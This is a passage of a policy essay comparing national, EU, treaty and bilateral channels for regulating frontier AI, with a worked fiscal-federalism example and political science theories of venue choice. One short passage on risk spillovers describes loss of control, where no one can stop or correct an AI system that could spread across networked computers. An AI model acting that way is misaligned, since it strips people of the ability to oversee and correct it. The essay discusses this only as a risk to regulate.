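# Choosing between national and supranational channels for regulating frontier AI

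## What channels can a government use to regulate frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions in biology. Governments that want rules for the strongest models are mostly concerned about severe harms, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or a loss of human control. They can act through several channels, meaning the bodies or levels of government that make and enforce rules: a national parliament, a ministry with licensing powers, the European Union (EU), a treaty, a United Nations process, a summit, a small group of allies, or a deal with a single rival.

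Because the most advanced models keep changing, lawmakers need a proxy for the frontier. Most have chosen the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to a comparison of nine frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, California and New York cover models above 10²⁶ FLOPs whose developers earn at least $500 million a year. The EU applies its heaviest duties from 10²⁵ FLOPs, and its AI Office can also designate a smaller model. Estimates published by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026 put three models above 10²⁶ FLOPs and about eighteen above 10²⁵. Compute is a rough proxy, however. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones.

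Only a handful of firms have the computing power, expertise and money to build frontier models. The best known (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) are American, and an opinion column, The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, calls China the only other country with genuine frontier capability. A government can regulate a model's development directly only if the developer is based in its territory. The US and China can therefore, in principle, impose rules on a company while it is still training a model. Most other governments have to wait until the model reaches their market and set conditions for selling it. Even that is hard with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The same column notes that Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America.

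### National statutes and executive tools

A national statute is the simplest channel. A legislature passes it, it binds companies within the country's jurisdiction, and domestic regulators and courts enforce it. No other country has to agree, and a later legislature can repeal it by the same procedure.

The United States has made little use of this channel at the federal level. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December 2026 that states were moving ahead without a comprehensive federal law. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, but one of its two sponsors was still rewriting it in November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State laws fill part of the gap. California's SB 53, in effect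 since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's statute takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Baker McKenzie explains that a developer may meet California's incident-reporting duty by complying with federal rules if the state's emergency office has first designated those rules as equivalent.

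Executive tools work faster, because a ministry or president can use powers that a legislature granted long ago. China regulates AI at home largely in this way. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries, not the legislature, issued its rules on algorithm registries, generative AI and the labelling of synthetic content. The main US example is export controls, for which the Commerce Department writes the rules, grants or refuses licences and investigates breaches. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several actions the department took without a new vote in Congress. By 11 May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. On 16 November it issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later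 it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, a register of foreign firms that face special licensing requirements.

Export controls are national measures that can have effects far beyond a country's borders. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US federal government used an export-control directive to block non-US citizens from access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls are also unstable, because a department has the discretion to relax a licence policy about as easily as it can tighten one.

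Governments also regulate through spending. They can write safety terms into their purchasing contracts, but these bind only the vendors that want the business. Spending conditions can also discourage regulation. For example, a December 2025 executive order barred US states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

Some executive instruments create no legal duty. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, evaluates models before release under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" has been the US government's term for AI since that month and implies no particular level of capability). The signatories pledged internal monitoring, outside auditors and board oversight. President Trump called the pledges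 "morally binding", but a company can abandon them without breaking any law.

### How EU law binds its members

The EU is the one supranational channel that matters for AI in practice. A supranational body makes law that directly binds its member states and the firms in them, whereas an intergovernmental arrangement depends on agreement between states, each of which can refuse or leave. National ministers in the Council vote on most EU legislation by qualified majority (15 of the 27 states, representing 65 per cent of the population), so a law can bind a government that voted against it. The EU regulated AI through a "regulation". According to *European Union regulations*, a summary on the EU's official legal database, EUR-Lex, a regulation applies in member states as soon as it takes effect, without needing a national law to implement it, and individuals can invoke it before national courts.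 Governments have to ratify a treaty, however, and many countries then need a statute of their own before the treaty binds companies.

The AI Act, which the Council and the European Parliament adopted in 2024, also limits what member states may do on their own. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, writes that the Act was meant to cover harms to safety and fundamental rights that existing law missed, and to keep member states from breaking up the single market with diverging AI rules. The Act's first recital says that the regulation prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act authorises it. A recital explains a law and is not an operative rule, but the Act's main legal basis, the treaty article on harmonising the single market, supports the same reading. Member states keep some room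 to act, for instance through labour law and the protection of minors, where their rules are not specific to AI.

National authorities play a minor part in enforcing the EU's AI Act for frontier models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, describes a hybrid system that divides enforcement between national authorities and the European Commission, the EU's executive. National authorities police AI systems, such as hiring tools or medical devices. The Commission has sole authority over general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. Each member state has a seat on a European AI Board, but the board only advises and coordinates. National enforcement also started slowly. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states.

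The Commission's own powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs an online guide to the Act, sets out how they work:

- The Commission can demand documents and information from a provider.
- If the answers fall short, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
- It can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
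- It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

All this applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says an evaluation can extend to source code, and ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. National authorities can ask the Commission to use them, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, but the Commission decides whether to act. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

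A member state cannot withdraw from the AI Act while staying in the EU. Some states have opt-outs from certain EU regulations, but otherwise a dissatisfied government must either persuade the others to amend the law or leave the Union, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in 2026, postponing the duties for high-risk systems. France or Germany therefore has fewer options than the United States or the United Kingdom. It can vote in the Council, sign declarations and attach terms to what it buys, but it has little room to pass its own frontier-model statute.

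### Agreements between governments

A treaty is the most formal intergovernmental channel. Governments negotiate the text, and it binds the states that ratify it, which usually implement it on their own territory. To leave, a state typically gives notice and waits a fixed period. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024.

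UN processes are slow and normally produce recommendations. The Indian Express column cites the rules for state conduct in cyberspace as a precedent. A group of government experts first met in 2004, and its 2015 report contained eleven voluntary norms. A permanent mechanism has since taken over the work, but it is still non-binding. The UN's scientific panel on AI assesses evidence and cannot regulate anyone. A state does not need a way to exit such a process, because it never took on an obligation.

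The same is largely true of declarations at the AI summits, the code of conduct that the G7 group of rich democracies agreed in 2023, and the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Companies have made pledges too. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which now have 20 signatories by CSIS's count, but nobody can penalise a company for failing to keep them. An outside tracker that CSIS cites gave Anthropic a B– for keeping its Seoul promises and graded the other leading developers C or worse.

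A minilateral group is a small set of states that choose one another because they share an interest. Its members write the terms, and each applies them at home. A member can usually leave by no longer taking part. Pax Silica, a US-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, is the main American example. China has also been gathering partners. Asia Times reported AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026.

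A two-party deal has the fewest participants and often the least detailed text. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on the technology and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate statements the two governments issued. The American statement refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" meeting "by November", and the Chinese statement to an "AI Dialogue" meeting "in November". By the middle of that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A further understanding, that humans must always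 take part in military decisions, has no published text. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* traces it to a television interview with the US Treasury secretary. Either side could drop such an understanding without any formal step. A two-party deal does, however, involve both governments that can regulate frontier developers at the source, which no EU law does.

### The main instruments in late 2026

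| Instrument | Channel | Legal force | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Supranational | Binding on providers in the EU market | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | National (state statute) | Binding on large developers | California attorney general |
| Chinese rules on algorithms, generative AI and labelling | National (executive) | Binding | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries |
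| US export controls on AI chips | National (executive) | Binding | US Commerce Department |
| US pre-release testing agreements | National (executive) | Voluntary | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | National (executive) | Voluntary | None; companies hire auditors |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Treaty | Binds only states that ratify | Each party, with joint review |
| UN scientific panel on AI | UN process | Advisory | None |
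| OECD AI principles | Informal commitment | Non-binding | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Informal commitment | Voluntary company pledges | None |
| Pax Silica | Minilateral group | Political declaration | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two-party deal | Political understanding | None |

The level of government in the table's second column is a poor guide to the legal force in the third. The national entries include both the Commerce Department's licences and an accord that nobody can enforce, and most of the international entries bind no one. The level of government also doesn't determine how strict a rule is. CSIS finds that the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any current US state law. Yet Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, while the AI Act leaves outside evaluation optional. The EU's code of practice does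 call for it, with exceptions, but companies choose whether to sign the code. The California bill that Newsom vetoed would have gone further still, with a shutdown requirement and duties for operators of computing clusters, and EU legislators never considered either. California instead passed the milder SB 53. According to Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models*, it carries civil penalties of at most $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue.

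The instruments often set similar expectations for developers. CSIS found the same four measures in all nine frameworks it compared, both voluntary and binding: a written safety framework, its publication, an assessment of the model's risks, and steps to reduce them. Many companies had already begun to do some of this on their own initiative. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They noted that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of it into law.

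## When do countries gain from regulating together, and when from regulating alone?

Economists in the field of fiscal federalism have studied for half a century which tasks a central government should take on and which it should leave to provinces or towns. They deal mostly with taxes and public services, but the main trade-off they study also applies to AI rules. A joint rule can take account of spillovers, the benefits or harms that one country's rule, or lack of one, causes in another, while separate rules can fit what each country wants.

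### The decentralisation theorem

The economist Wallace Oates set out the trade-off in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. His decentralisation theorem concerns a public good, such as street lighting, whose benefits stay inside one district. If the good costs the same whether a local or a central government provides it, local governments that each choose the efficient level for their district will do at least as well as a central government that sets one level for everybody. The local governments will do better if the districts want different amounts.

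The theorem depends on the assumption that the centre treats all districts alike. If a central government knew what each district wanted, it could give each a different amount, and local control would lose its advantage. Oates (2002) gave two reasons why this is unlikely in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*. A central agency knows less than local governments about local preferences and costs, and even a well-informed one faces political pressure to treat everyone equally. Both reasons apply to AI. An EU statute with looser requirements for French developers than for German ones would be hard to pass in the Council.

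When benefits cross borders, the theorem no longer determines whether countries should regulate alone or together. A government that chooses alone counts only the benefits to its own people, so it regulates too little. A central government counts everyone's benefits but imposes the same level of regulation on every country. Which does less harm depends on how large the spillovers are and how much the countries' preferences differ.

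Alesina, Angeloni and Etro (2005), in *International Unions*, applied this reasoning to sovereign countries, which can decline to join. The countries in their model are equal in size and differ only in how much they value a public good. In a "rigid union", all members adopt the same policy by majority vote, so the policy is the one the median member prefers. They show that such a union consists of countries with similar preferences, and that it tends to be bigger when spillovers are larger, because members gain more from coordinating.

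The model assumes that only members receive the spillovers, which fits AI badly. If the United States stops a company from releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen, countries outside any agreement benefit too. Alesina and colleagues note that relaxing the assumption would not essentially change their results. Still, a country that is protected either way has less reason to join and contribute.

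### A worked example

Two countries and some invented numbers are enough to show how the forces balance. Country i chooses how strict to make its rules for frontier developers, a number sᵢ. Its payoff is

aᵢ(sᵢ + k·sⱼ) − sᵢ²/2

Here aᵢ is how much the country values safety, and sⱼ is the strictness of the other country's rules. The spillover, k, is the protection a country gets from one unit of strictness abroad, as a fraction of what it gets from one unit at home. Foreign rules give it no protection at k = 0 and protect it as much as its own rules do at k = 1. The last term is the cost of regulating, which rises faster as rules get stricter. Country 1 values safety more (a₁ = 14) than country 2 does (a₂ = 6).

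A country regulating alone tightens its rules until the domestic benefit of one more unit of strictness, aᵢ, equals the cost, sᵢ. Each country therefore sets sᵢ = aᵢ, which gives 14 and 6, and ignores the protection its rules give the other. If the two must share one rule, s, their combined payoff is (1 + k)(a₁ + a₂)s − s², which peaks at s = (1 + k)(a₁ + a₂)/2, so the best uniform rule is 12 when k = 0.2 and 13 when k = 0.3.

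| Spillover and arrangement | Strictness (country 1, country 2) | Payoff, country 1 | Payoff, country 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.2, separate rules | 14, 6 | 114.8 | 34.8 | 149.6 |
| k = 0.2, uniform rule | 12, 12 | 129.6 | 14.4 | 144.0 |
| k = 0.3, separate rules | 14, 6 | 123.2 | 43.2 | 166.4 |
| k = 0.3, uniform rule | 13, 13 | 152.1 | 16.9 | 169.0 |
| k = 0.3, tailored agreement | 15.8, 10.2 | 139.2 | 37.6 | 176.8 |

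Separate rules do better when the spillover, k, is 0.2 (149.6 against 144), and the uniform rule does better when k is 0.3 (169 against 166.4). The break-even spillover is about 0.27, and it rises as the countries' preferences move further apart. If the countries valued safety at 16 and 4, it would be about 0.34. If both valued it at 10, the uniform rule would do better at any spillover above zero. The case for a common rule is therefore strongest among countries with similar preferences.

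A larger k always favours the uniform rule in this example, but this isn't true in general. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (Koethenbuerger, 2008) showed that growing spillovers can reduce the advantage of centralising when separate governments would spend more than a central one.

### Why countries may refuse an efficient rule

At k = 0.3 the uniform rule produces the larger total payoff, but country 2 would reject it because its own payoff would fall from 43.2 to 16.9. It would have to more than double its strictness, while country 1 would relax slightly. Country 1 would gain 28.9, slightly more than the 26.3 needed to compensate country 2. Other EU members could outvote a government in country 2's position, but a treaty would need that government's consent.

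The countries could do better with an agreement that sets a different level for each. If each country counts the other's benefit as well as its own, country 1 sets its level at a₁ + k·a₂ = 15.8 and country 2 at a₂ + k·a₁ = 10.2. The total rises to 176.8, the highest that any pair of rules can achieve at this spillover. Country 2 is still worse off than when it regulated alone and needs compensation of at least 5.6, which country 1 can provide from its gain of 16. The compensation could be money, but access to chips or to the strongest models might also work.

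The countries could also accept a total slightly below the maximum. If country 1 set its strictness at 16 and country 2 at 8, their payoffs would be 129.6 and 44.8, for a total of 174.4. Both would do better than they would by regulating separately, and neither would have to pay the other. Country 2 accepts this deal because country 1 tightens its rules too. But either country could gain 2 points by returning to the strictness it would choose alone while the other kept its word, so the deal needs some way of checking compliance.

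Tailored agreements also require governments to know each other's preferences, which, as Alesina and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot verify. A government has a strong incentive to understate how much it cares about safety if it expects a lighter duty or a bigger payment in return. Even if an independent authority could set different policies for different members, countries could try to tilt the joint decision by sending representatives whose views differ from their own.

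They therefore looked at simpler arrangements that offer every member the same terms but let their policies differ, such as a minimum standard that members may exceed. In the worked example, a floor of 10.2 at k = 0.3 would leave country 1 at 14 and produce a total of 175.2, compared with 169 under the uniform rule, though country 2 would again need compensation. But when members vote on the floor, the median country has a reason to keep it low, because it expects the keenest members to go further at their own expense. As a result, the countries that care most about a policy may be the only ones that prefer a uniform rule to a floor they are free to exceed.

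In another arrangement, the union subsidizes each member's own efforts. The right subsidy rate leads every country to the efficient level of effort, but in the model members vote for that rate only if the median country's preference matches the average. A third arrangement lets some members go ahead without the rest, as some EU states did with the single currency and common border controls.

The scope of a union also matters. Alesina and colleagues compared a union that can centralise any policy with one that commits in advance to centralise only the policies with the strongest spillovers. The limited union attracts at least as many members, and a majority of them prefer it. Countries hesitate to join an open-ended union because they expect the median member to keep extending the union's powers. This favours a narrow agreement on the most dangerous AI capabilities over a general AI treaty.

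### Arbitrage and races to weaker rules

In the example, developers stay where they are and obey the rules. Real companies can also move an activity to a place with weaker rules, which is called regulatory arbitrage. In a 2025 article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game with several moves. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies decide whether to comply or evade. The government then either steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. Finally, companies can leave the market. The result may be no regulation, general compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or withdrawal, as when Google and Meta left China rather than accept its censorship laws.

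The harm from regulatory arbitrage depends on the risk. If the maker of a biased hiring tool leaves a country and stops serving employers there, local job-seekers are safe from it. If a company moves abroad to train a model that could help with biological weapons, the strict country loses the company but is still exposed to the danger. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that national regulation may fail to manage AI risks even within the country that adopts it, because access to AI products and the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders. Market-access rules such as the EU's still apply to a developer that has moved, but only while it wants to sell in that market.

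Arbitrage can also push governments that compete for AI companies to loosen their rules in turn, which economists call a race to the bottom. Lancieri and colleagues saw a step in this direction in January 2025, when a US executive order rescinded earlier safety measures and, in their view, invited companies to move to a more permissive country. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow domestic developers if they believe other countries are not doing the same. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, reports estimates of 14 to 17 per cent for the probability of catastrophic outcomes from competitive dynamics and governance failure under business as usual.

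Oates doubted that such races are common. In some standard models, competition between governments leads each to provide the right level of public services. If governments behave strategically or cannot use some taxes, the same models can produce standards that are too lax, but they give little indication of how large the damage would be. He found the evidence reassuring. In the 1980s the Reagan administration gave US states more responsibility for environmental management, and none of the handful of studies of that period found a fall in spending on pollution control or a decline in environmental quality. In a simulation by the economist Ian Parry, the typical loss from tax competition was around 3 per cent of the revenue raised, but it shrank and then became a gain as he allowed for officials who like large budgets.

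Oates concluded that advocates of harmonisation should make their case issue by issue, which is fair. His evidence is a good reason not to assume that competition between governments always leads to a race to the bottom. But it concerns pollution and taxes in states that share a federal government and are not military rivals, so it is a weak basis for confidence that countries regulating frontier AI separately would avoid one.

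### Duplicate costs and useful experiments

Complying with several regimes usually costs companies more than complying with one. A developer that sells in both countries has to learn two sets of rules, file two sets of reports and perhaps run two sets of tests. In the worked example, separate rules come out 5.6 points ahead at k = 0.2, so duplicated costs above that amount would make the uniform rule better even if the spillover stayed the same. Because EU members share a single market, avoiding these costs is one reason for the EU to set common rules even for hiring tools, whose harms mostly stay in one country.

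Governments can avoid some of the duplication and still keep their own standards, for example by accepting each other's tests. California's law can similarly accept compliance with equivalent federal rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on civilisational risk, argues that countries can coordinate without identical regulation, but that they need to attend to the gaps created when AI is developed and used across borders.

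Separate regimes let governments learn from one another, a benefit that the example ignores. Oates (1999) surveyed research on this idea, known as "laboratory federalism", in *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism*. Such learning matters for AI because nobody is yet sure which safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench useless or harmful rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. If Illinois requires independent audits while California relies on published safety frameworks, other lawmakers can compare the results. Bengio and colleagues list the loss of such experiments among the drawbacks of international coordination, along with constraints on sovereignty and long negotiations. A joint rule may also be harder to correct. The best AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years even within one country.

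The case for letting countries experiment with different rules is strongest where spillovers are small, because the country running the experiment then bears most of the consequences. Separate rules tend to do well in those cases anyway. A lax rule on hiring tools mainly puts a country's own residents at risk, while a lax rule on models able to help design pathogens endangers people everywhere. For the larger dangers, countries can still experiment with rules stricter than a shared minimum.

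### Rules that serve national interests

The governments in the example care only about safety and its cost. Real governments may also write rules to help their own firms, either by regulating them lightly or by adding requirements that foreign rivals find hard to meet. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), the journal article behind the ProMarket piece, includes privacy and intellectual property law among the tools that governments use this way. Companies also try to influence the process. According to the ProMarket article, the French developer Mistral partly succeeded in the EU.

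Lancieri and colleagues think these pressures could lead to any of four states of global AI governance:

- **Multiple local regimes.** Countries regulate separately and tolerate some arbitrage. This works well when compliance is cheap and companies don't depend heavily on economies of scale.
- **International harmonisation.** Governments bridge their differences through treaties, mutual recognition or coordinated rulemaking. Companies may support this to cut their costs, as happened with merger control.
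- **Unilateral imposition.** Companies adopt one powerful jurisdiction's rules worldwide because separate versions cost too much (the "Brussels Effect").
- **Global fragmentation.** Each country insists on its own regime whatever the price, and companies have to build separate products or abandon markets.

They considered harmonisation and a Brussels Effect unlikely in the short to medium term. They forecast "strategic fragmentation", in which governments protect their independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate selectively, mostly within blocs of allies, when they benefit economically. The incident channel between the United States and China fits this forecast poorly, since the two are rivals and the channel has no obvious commercial purpose. Spillovers explain it better, because a serious AI incident in either country could harm both.

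Harmonised rules can also be weak. Lancieri and colleagues think the real danger is that companies might persuade governments everywhere to adopt the same light regulation. In the worked example, a shared rule of 5 would leave both countries worse off than separate rules.

### Which AI risks call for joint rules?

In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that international cooperation is costly and that many AI issues don't need it. They judged nine policy areas by four factors that give states a reason to cooperate: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven capacity to govern, and interoperability (whether national rules and standards work together). They found strong benefits from cooperation in areas including the governance of compute providers, the companies that supply computing power to developers.

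The spillover, k, is hard to measure for any of these areas, so any ranking has to be based on how each kind of harm spreads. An engineered pandemic is the clearest case of a high k. If someone uses a model to create a contagious pathogen, the disease will spread even to countries that regulated the model strictly. Cyberattacks come close, because an attacker in one country can use a model built in another against targets in a third. Dependence on shared models adds to the exposure. Bengio and colleagues point out that a few models support applications in healthcare, finance and other sectors, so a single vulnerability can cause failures in many places at once.

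Loss of control, in which no one can stop or correct an AI system, is a more speculative danger. Its likelihood affects how much a country values safety (the a in the formula), and governments can reasonably disagree about that. They have less room to disagree about the spillover, because a system that could operate through networked computers would not have to stay in the country where it was trained.

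Hiring is near the other end. A biased screening tool harms people who apply for jobs in the country where the employer uses it, and that country can inspect the employer, fine it or ban the tool whatever its neighbours do. Countries also differ in their labour laws and ideas of unfair treatment. Small spillovers and a wide gap in preferences both favour separate rules. Much of consumer protection is similar, although spillovers are somewhat larger when sellers reach customers from abroad.

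Some risks spill heavily across borders even though governments disagree deeply about how to regulate them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists disinformation, weapons and cyberattacks among the risks that extend beyond any single country. Yet governments differ sharply over what people may say and who should decide. The more their preferences differ, the larger the spillover must be for a uniform rule to work better than separate ones, so a common speech rule could do worse even though the content crosses borders freely.

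Spillovers are also stronger in some directions than in others. According to figures that Bengio and colleagues cite, US developers produced about 64 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 and Chinese developers about 24 per cent. An American rule on training frontier models would protect people in Kenya, but a Kenyan rule would do almost nothing for Americans. Countries without frontier developers therefore have much to gain from shared rules but can offer little strict regulation of their own in exchange. The United States and China can offer more, and each is exposed to what the other's developers do.

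This imbalance may not last. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, developers in many more countries will eventually be able to build models as dangerous as today's strongest, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would cover less and less of the risk.

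## How do political scientists explain which channel a government picks?

Many government choices don't fit the efficiency argument, under which governments would regulate jointly where spillovers are large and separately where they are small. EU members share detailed rules for hiring tools, while the United States and China have no binding agreement on models that could help someone make a pathogen. Political scientists explain such choices by asking who gains from each channel and who has the power to choose it.

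Six explanations cover much of the debate. They date from 1988 to 2014, before frontier AI was a policy issue, so the predictions about AI that follow extend each theory beyond its original subject.

### Interest groups look for friendlier venues

In *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why American policy on an issue can stay the same for decades and then change within a few years. Their answer begins with a small network that controls the issue. Such networks, according to *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems*, rely on close relationships between executive agencies, key members of Congress and interest groups, and strongly resist outside influence. They keep control as long as most people regard the issue as technical, or its results as good.

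Groups that keep losing inside the network can promote a different image of the issue and take it to another venue, such as a court, a rival committee or a state government, where the new image is more persuasive. The two tactics reinforce each other. A committee that takes up the issue attracts press coverage, which spreads the new image and gives other committees a reason to claim part of the issue. Once this starts, the old network can collapse quickly.

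Civilian nuclear power was their main example. In the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw the industry with little interference, and the press mostly presented nuclear power as progress. Opponents recast it as a danger and challenged reactors at licensing hearings and in court. Other congressional committees and state regulators also became involved. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

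The friendlier venue can also be international. Virginie Guiraudon applied the idea to migration in *European Integration and Migration Policy* (2000). Interior ministry officials who met resistance from national courts and migrants' advocates took immigration control to European working groups, where they had fewer opponents.

Applied to frontier AI, the theory predicts that companies and safety groups will support whichever level of government treats them best at the time, whatever they say about the proper level. It predicts that safety advocates who cannot get a federal statute will turn to Sacramento, Albany or Brussels, and that companies that dislike the resulting state laws will ask Congress for pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The trade group CCIA's argument for a single AI rulebook fits this pattern. In the EU, the AI Act largely closes off national parliaments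 as an alternative, so companies that object to it would mostly press Brussels to amend it. The theory also predicts that a serious accident would lead new committees and agencies to claim the issue, in addition to changing public opinion.

Evidence against the theory would include a group that kept backing its favourite level of government after that level turned hostile, or a government that moved AI to a new channel while the same network stayed in control and the image of AI did not change. The theory is also weaker in China, where interest groups have few independent venues to choose from.

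### Leaders bargain abroad and at home at once

Venue shopping describes interest groups better than it describes a head of government, who has to deal with those groups and with foreign leaders at the same time. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, treated this as a game at two tables. Negotiators from different countries reach a tentative agreement at Level I, and each takes it home for ratification at Level II. Putnam used "ratification" broadly, to cover a vote in the US Senate as well as the consent of any ministry, union or army whose cooperation the deal needs. Nobody at home can amend the text without reopening the talks. The agreements that would pass at home make up a country's "win-set", and two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

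Suppose two governments are negotiating how strict a shared rule for AI developers should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first wants strict rules, and its legislature would ratify anything from 40 up. The second wants lenient rules, and its legislature would ratify anything up to 70. Any number between 40 and 70 would pass in both countries. If the second country required a larger majority, and this lowered its limit to 55, outcomes above 55 would no longer be possible and its government would probably get a better bargain. If the limit fell to 35, there would be no deal. A government whose legislature would ratify few outcomes can therefore extract more from its partners, but at a higher risk of getting no deal. American negotiators used this tactic in the Panama Canal talks when they warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

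Putnam opens with the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. Helmut Schmidt of West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, Takeo Fukuda of Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. The three governments carried out nearly all of this, although American oil prices were not due to reach world levels until October 1981. In each country, a faction already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but was too weak to win alone. Schmidt acted reluctant in public and let other leaders push him into a stimulus that he privately favoured. Putnam concluded that foreign pressure and domestic support were both necessary, though he conceded that it is hard to prove what would have happened without the summit.

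He also distinguished two ways a government can break a promise. It may cheat because it gains from cheating, or it may fail to deliver because people at home refuse to go along, which he called involuntary defection. At Bonn, the other leaders worried much more about whether Carter could deliver than about whether he would cheat.

On this theory, governments should favour channels that need little ratification. A US president who cannot count on 67 senators to approve a treaty can still set up a dialogue or an incident channel, neither of which needs a Senate vote. China's leaders also have constituents in Putnam's broad sense, because ministries, the armed forces and AI companies would all have to cooperate with a serious agreement.

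The thin US–China understanding of September 2026 is weak evidence for Putnam's theory, since almost any theory predicts thin agreements between rivals. His claim about factions allows a harder test. It would cast serious doubt on the theory if Washington or Beijing agreed to foreign inspection of its data centres, and went through with it, although no important domestic group had wanted it. So would leaders repeatedly declining to make such a deal despite ample domestic support.

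### Large markets set the terms

Putnam treats every government as facing the same basic problem. Daniel Drezner argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that only a few great powers have much influence on global rules. He defined great powers by the size of their internal markets and identified them as the United States and the EU.

Drezner starts from the cost of changing domestic rules to match foreign ones. Companies may have to redesign products, and voters may lose protections they value. A government weighs these adjustment costs against what its economy would gain from a common rule. If the large markets can agree at low cost, other countries tend to follow, because their exporters need access and because a large market can threaten to withhold it. If the large markets disagree, no international organisation or campaign group can produce an effective global standard. Drezner derived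 four outcomes from two kinds of disagreement:

| | Large markets agree with each other | Large markets disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Other governments have similar interests to at least one large market | Harmonised standards, effective almost everywhere | Rival standards, with each large market recruiting allies |
| Other governments have very different interests | Club standards, written by a small group and pressed on the rest | Sham standards, which exist on paper and go unenforced |

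His example of rival standards is genetically modified food. American farmers had already planted modified crops on a large scale, so European-style restrictions would have been expensive for them. European governments faced consumers who distrusted the crops. The EU supported a UN biosafety protocol that lets countries refuse imports as a precaution, while the United States challenged European restrictions at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Each tried to win over developing countries, and neither adopted the other's rules.

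Frontier AI has a similar split. Strict limits on training would cost the United States more than the EU, because most of the leading developers are American. Drezner's theory therefore predicts rival or sham standards where rules are demanding, and harmonised standards where measures cost little. The four measures that CSIS found in all nine frameworks, such as a written safety framework, fit the prediction for low-cost measures. They fit less well with his view that governments lead and companies follow, since many companies had begun taking such steps before any law required them.

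Market size is also an imperfect measure of power over frontier AI, because the EU's large market gives it little direct say over how American and Chinese companies train their models. Drezner's theory would be much less plausible if an effective worldwide standard emerged over a large market's objections, or if smaller countries safely ignored a rule that all the large markets supported and enforced.

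### Governments choose among overlapping forums

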